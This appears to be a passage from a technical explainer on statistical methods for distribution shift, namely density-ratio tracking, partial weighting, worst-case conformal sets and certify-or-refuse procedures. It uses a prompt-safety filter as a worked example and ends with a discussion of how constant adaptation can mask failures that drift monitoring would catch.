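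### Tracking a moving density ratio

Under covariate shift, developers can instead keep updating the density ratio, which requires no labels from deployment. They still have to decide how much past data to use, but Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single window with a method called Accous:

1. Start separate density-ratio estimators on stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. About 20 are active at once after a million rounds.
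2. After each round, update every active estimator with the new unlabelled inputs.
3. Combine the estimators, giving more weight to those that have recently performed well.
4. Retrain the model on the source data with the resulting weights.

The method's error depends on the total drift V_T, the sum of the changes in the input distribution from each round to the next. Over T rounds, the model's average excess loss is at most about (V_T/T)^(1/3), ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the error due to limited source data. Eight times as much drift over the same number of rounds therefore doubles the bound. If the distribution doesn't change, the bound falls to about 1/√T.

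For the filter, an increase in the share of long prompts from 10% to 50% adds 0.8 to V_T, whether it is sudden or gradual. If the share returns to 10% every night, V_T keeps growing and the bound stops shrinking. The theory also requires P(Y|X) to stay the same and the logarithm of the density ratio to be linear in the chosen features.

Zhang and colleagues compared Accous with a model that never adapts and with a version that estimates the ratio from all past inputs. The table gives average classification errors over 10,000 rounds of five new inputs each.

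| Data and shift | No adaptation | All past inputs | Accous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer data, slow drift | 10.3% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Breast-cancer data, random jumps | 11.7% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Digit images, slow drift | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Digit images, random jumps | 11.3% | 13.4% | 10.3% |

Using all past inputs worked best for slow drift in the breast-cancer data, but on digit images with random jumps it was worse than not adapting. Accous beat the fixed model in all four cases. Every shift came from mixing two distributions, so the tests don't show how well Accous adapts to shifts in real traffic.

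### Partial weighting and model averaging

Full weights can make a model depend on a few source examples, which increases its variance. Partial weighting reduces this variance by replacing each weight w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). In 2000, Shimodaira proposed choosing λ with an information criterion, and in 2007 Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a weighted form of cross-validation.

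With λ = 0.5, the filter's weights of 0.556 and 5 become 0.745 and 2.24. Divided by their average, they represent a 75/25 mix of short and long prompts. The effective sample size rises from 360 to 800, but the estimated error is 6.5% instead of 11%. Partial weights are therefore a poor way to estimate error after a large shift. They are more useful in training, where a slightly wrong mix may do less harm than a noisy fit.

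In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model at each of several values of λ and average the fits, choosing the proportions with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They prove that when the linear model is misspecified, the result is, in large samples, as good as the best possible average of those fits. In their simulations, averaging often did better than choosing a single λ. The method still needs a sample of target inputs, so developers have to decide when the target population began.

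### Guarding against every shift within a distance

Worst-case methods need no target data. Developers choose a maximum distance between source and target, then raise the conformal threshold until coverage holds for every distribution within that distance of the source. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the new threshold is a higher quantile of the same calibration scores. The guarantee also holds under concept shift, provided that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes by no more than the chosen distance.

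How much larger the prediction sets must be depends heavily on how the developers measure distance. With total variation, the formula in *When Environments Shift* (2026) implies that a 90% guarantee requires the 95% quantile at a distance of 0.05. At 0.1, the sets must include every label, and the filter's shift is much larger, at 0.4.

The chi-squared divergence gives a usable bound for the same shift. By the covariance formula, coverage can fall by at most the standard deviation of the weights (1.33 for the filter) times the standard deviation of a hit. At the 99.5% quantile, the largest possible drop is 1.33 × √(0.995 × 0.005), or 9.4 points, which leaves coverage of at least 90.1%. Without a shift, the sets would cover 99.5% of cases, so reviewers would have many more ambiguous prompts to check from the first day.

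Divergences like those Cauchois and colleagues use can't describe a target that contains inputs absent from the source data. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for such inputs by letting every case move slightly and a limited share change completely. Such protection can become useless if the developers are too cautious. In one experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a robust method set its threshold above the highest possible score in 34% of trials, so its prediction sets contained every label.

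Developers also have to guess the distance in advance. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from plausible shifts in existing data, but they call this approach heuristic. If the real shift is larger than the guess, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method does not reveal this.

### Refusing to certify

A system can also stop answering automatically when the data don't support a correction. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who wants at most a fraction α of the answers to be wrong and at least a fraction β of the traffic to receive an answer. Without the minimum share, a system could meet its error limit by answering almost nothing. The procedure tests a list of acceptance thresholds fixed in advance. It either certifies one that meets both requirements with high confidence or certifies none.

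The procedure relies mainly on labelled source data to certify the error, and on unlabelled target data to certify the share of inputs it answers. When the density ratio is unknown, developers need a further assumption, such as that the inputs divide into groups within which the ratio is constant. Liu and colleagues prove that if developers know only an upper limit on the ratio, no amount of data is enough to certify every case that is achievable with known weights.

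In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 when given the true weights but only eight when it had to estimate them. A worst-case method certified none. Liu and colleagues found no violations by either version of their procedure. They also tested a question-answering system trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but the procedure did not certify it for questions about news. A later analysis estimated that the required share could not be reached in any setting tested. Withholding certificates avoids false assurance, but an operator who gets one in fewer than 1% of settings will need another plan for the rest.

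### How the methods compare

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Cost when nothing has shifted | After a jump | During slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | A label soon after each prediction | Average miss rate approaches the target on any stream | Coverage keeps fluctuating | Extra misses until the level adjusts | Follows with a small lag |
| Density-ratio tracking | Labelled source data and a stream of unlabelled inputs | Limit on average excess loss, under covariate shift only | Noise from estimated weights | Recovers as estimators with recent data gain weight | Follows, with an error that grows with the speed |
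| Partial weighting with averaging | Labelled source data and a sample of target inputs | Close to the best average of the fits in large samples, under covariate shift only | Some noise from estimated weights | Needs a new target sample | The target sample mixes stages of the drift |
| Worst-case sets | Labelled source data and a chosen distance | Coverage for every shift within the distance | Larger sets at all times | Protects at once if the jump is within the distance | Protects until the drift exceeds the distance |
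| Refusal to certify | Labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and usually a model of the shift | Limits on errors and abstentions, or no certificate | May refuse although the system works | Needs new target inputs and a new check | Certificate goes out of date |

### What constant adaptation can hide

Researchers who favour detection reply that constant adaptation can hide a failure that people should know about. Suppose a new policy makes the filter wrong about a whole topic. If labels arrive quickly, ACI enlarges the prediction sets until they again contain the correct label 90% of the time. More sets now contain both "harmful" and "harmless", so more prompts go to human reviewers. A dashboard that shows only coverage looks normal, even though the filter still applies the old policy and needs retraining.

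Prinster and colleagues give the example of a new microbial strain that makes sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, especially severe in children. A hospital could not tell from wider intervals for every patient that its model now underestimates the risk to children. They therefore designed WATCH to raise alarms as well as adapt.

An average can also hide which inputs are affected. After the filter's jump, ACI could reach its 10% target by missing no labels for short prompts and 20% for long ones. People who send long prompts would then get 80% coverage instead of 90%.

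This objection is strongest against systems that report only the corrected result. Developers who use ACI can also monitor the working level and the size of the sets. A fall in the level from 0.1 to 0.02 is nearly four times its typical variation in stable traffic, so it can trigger an alarm while the correction is already running.
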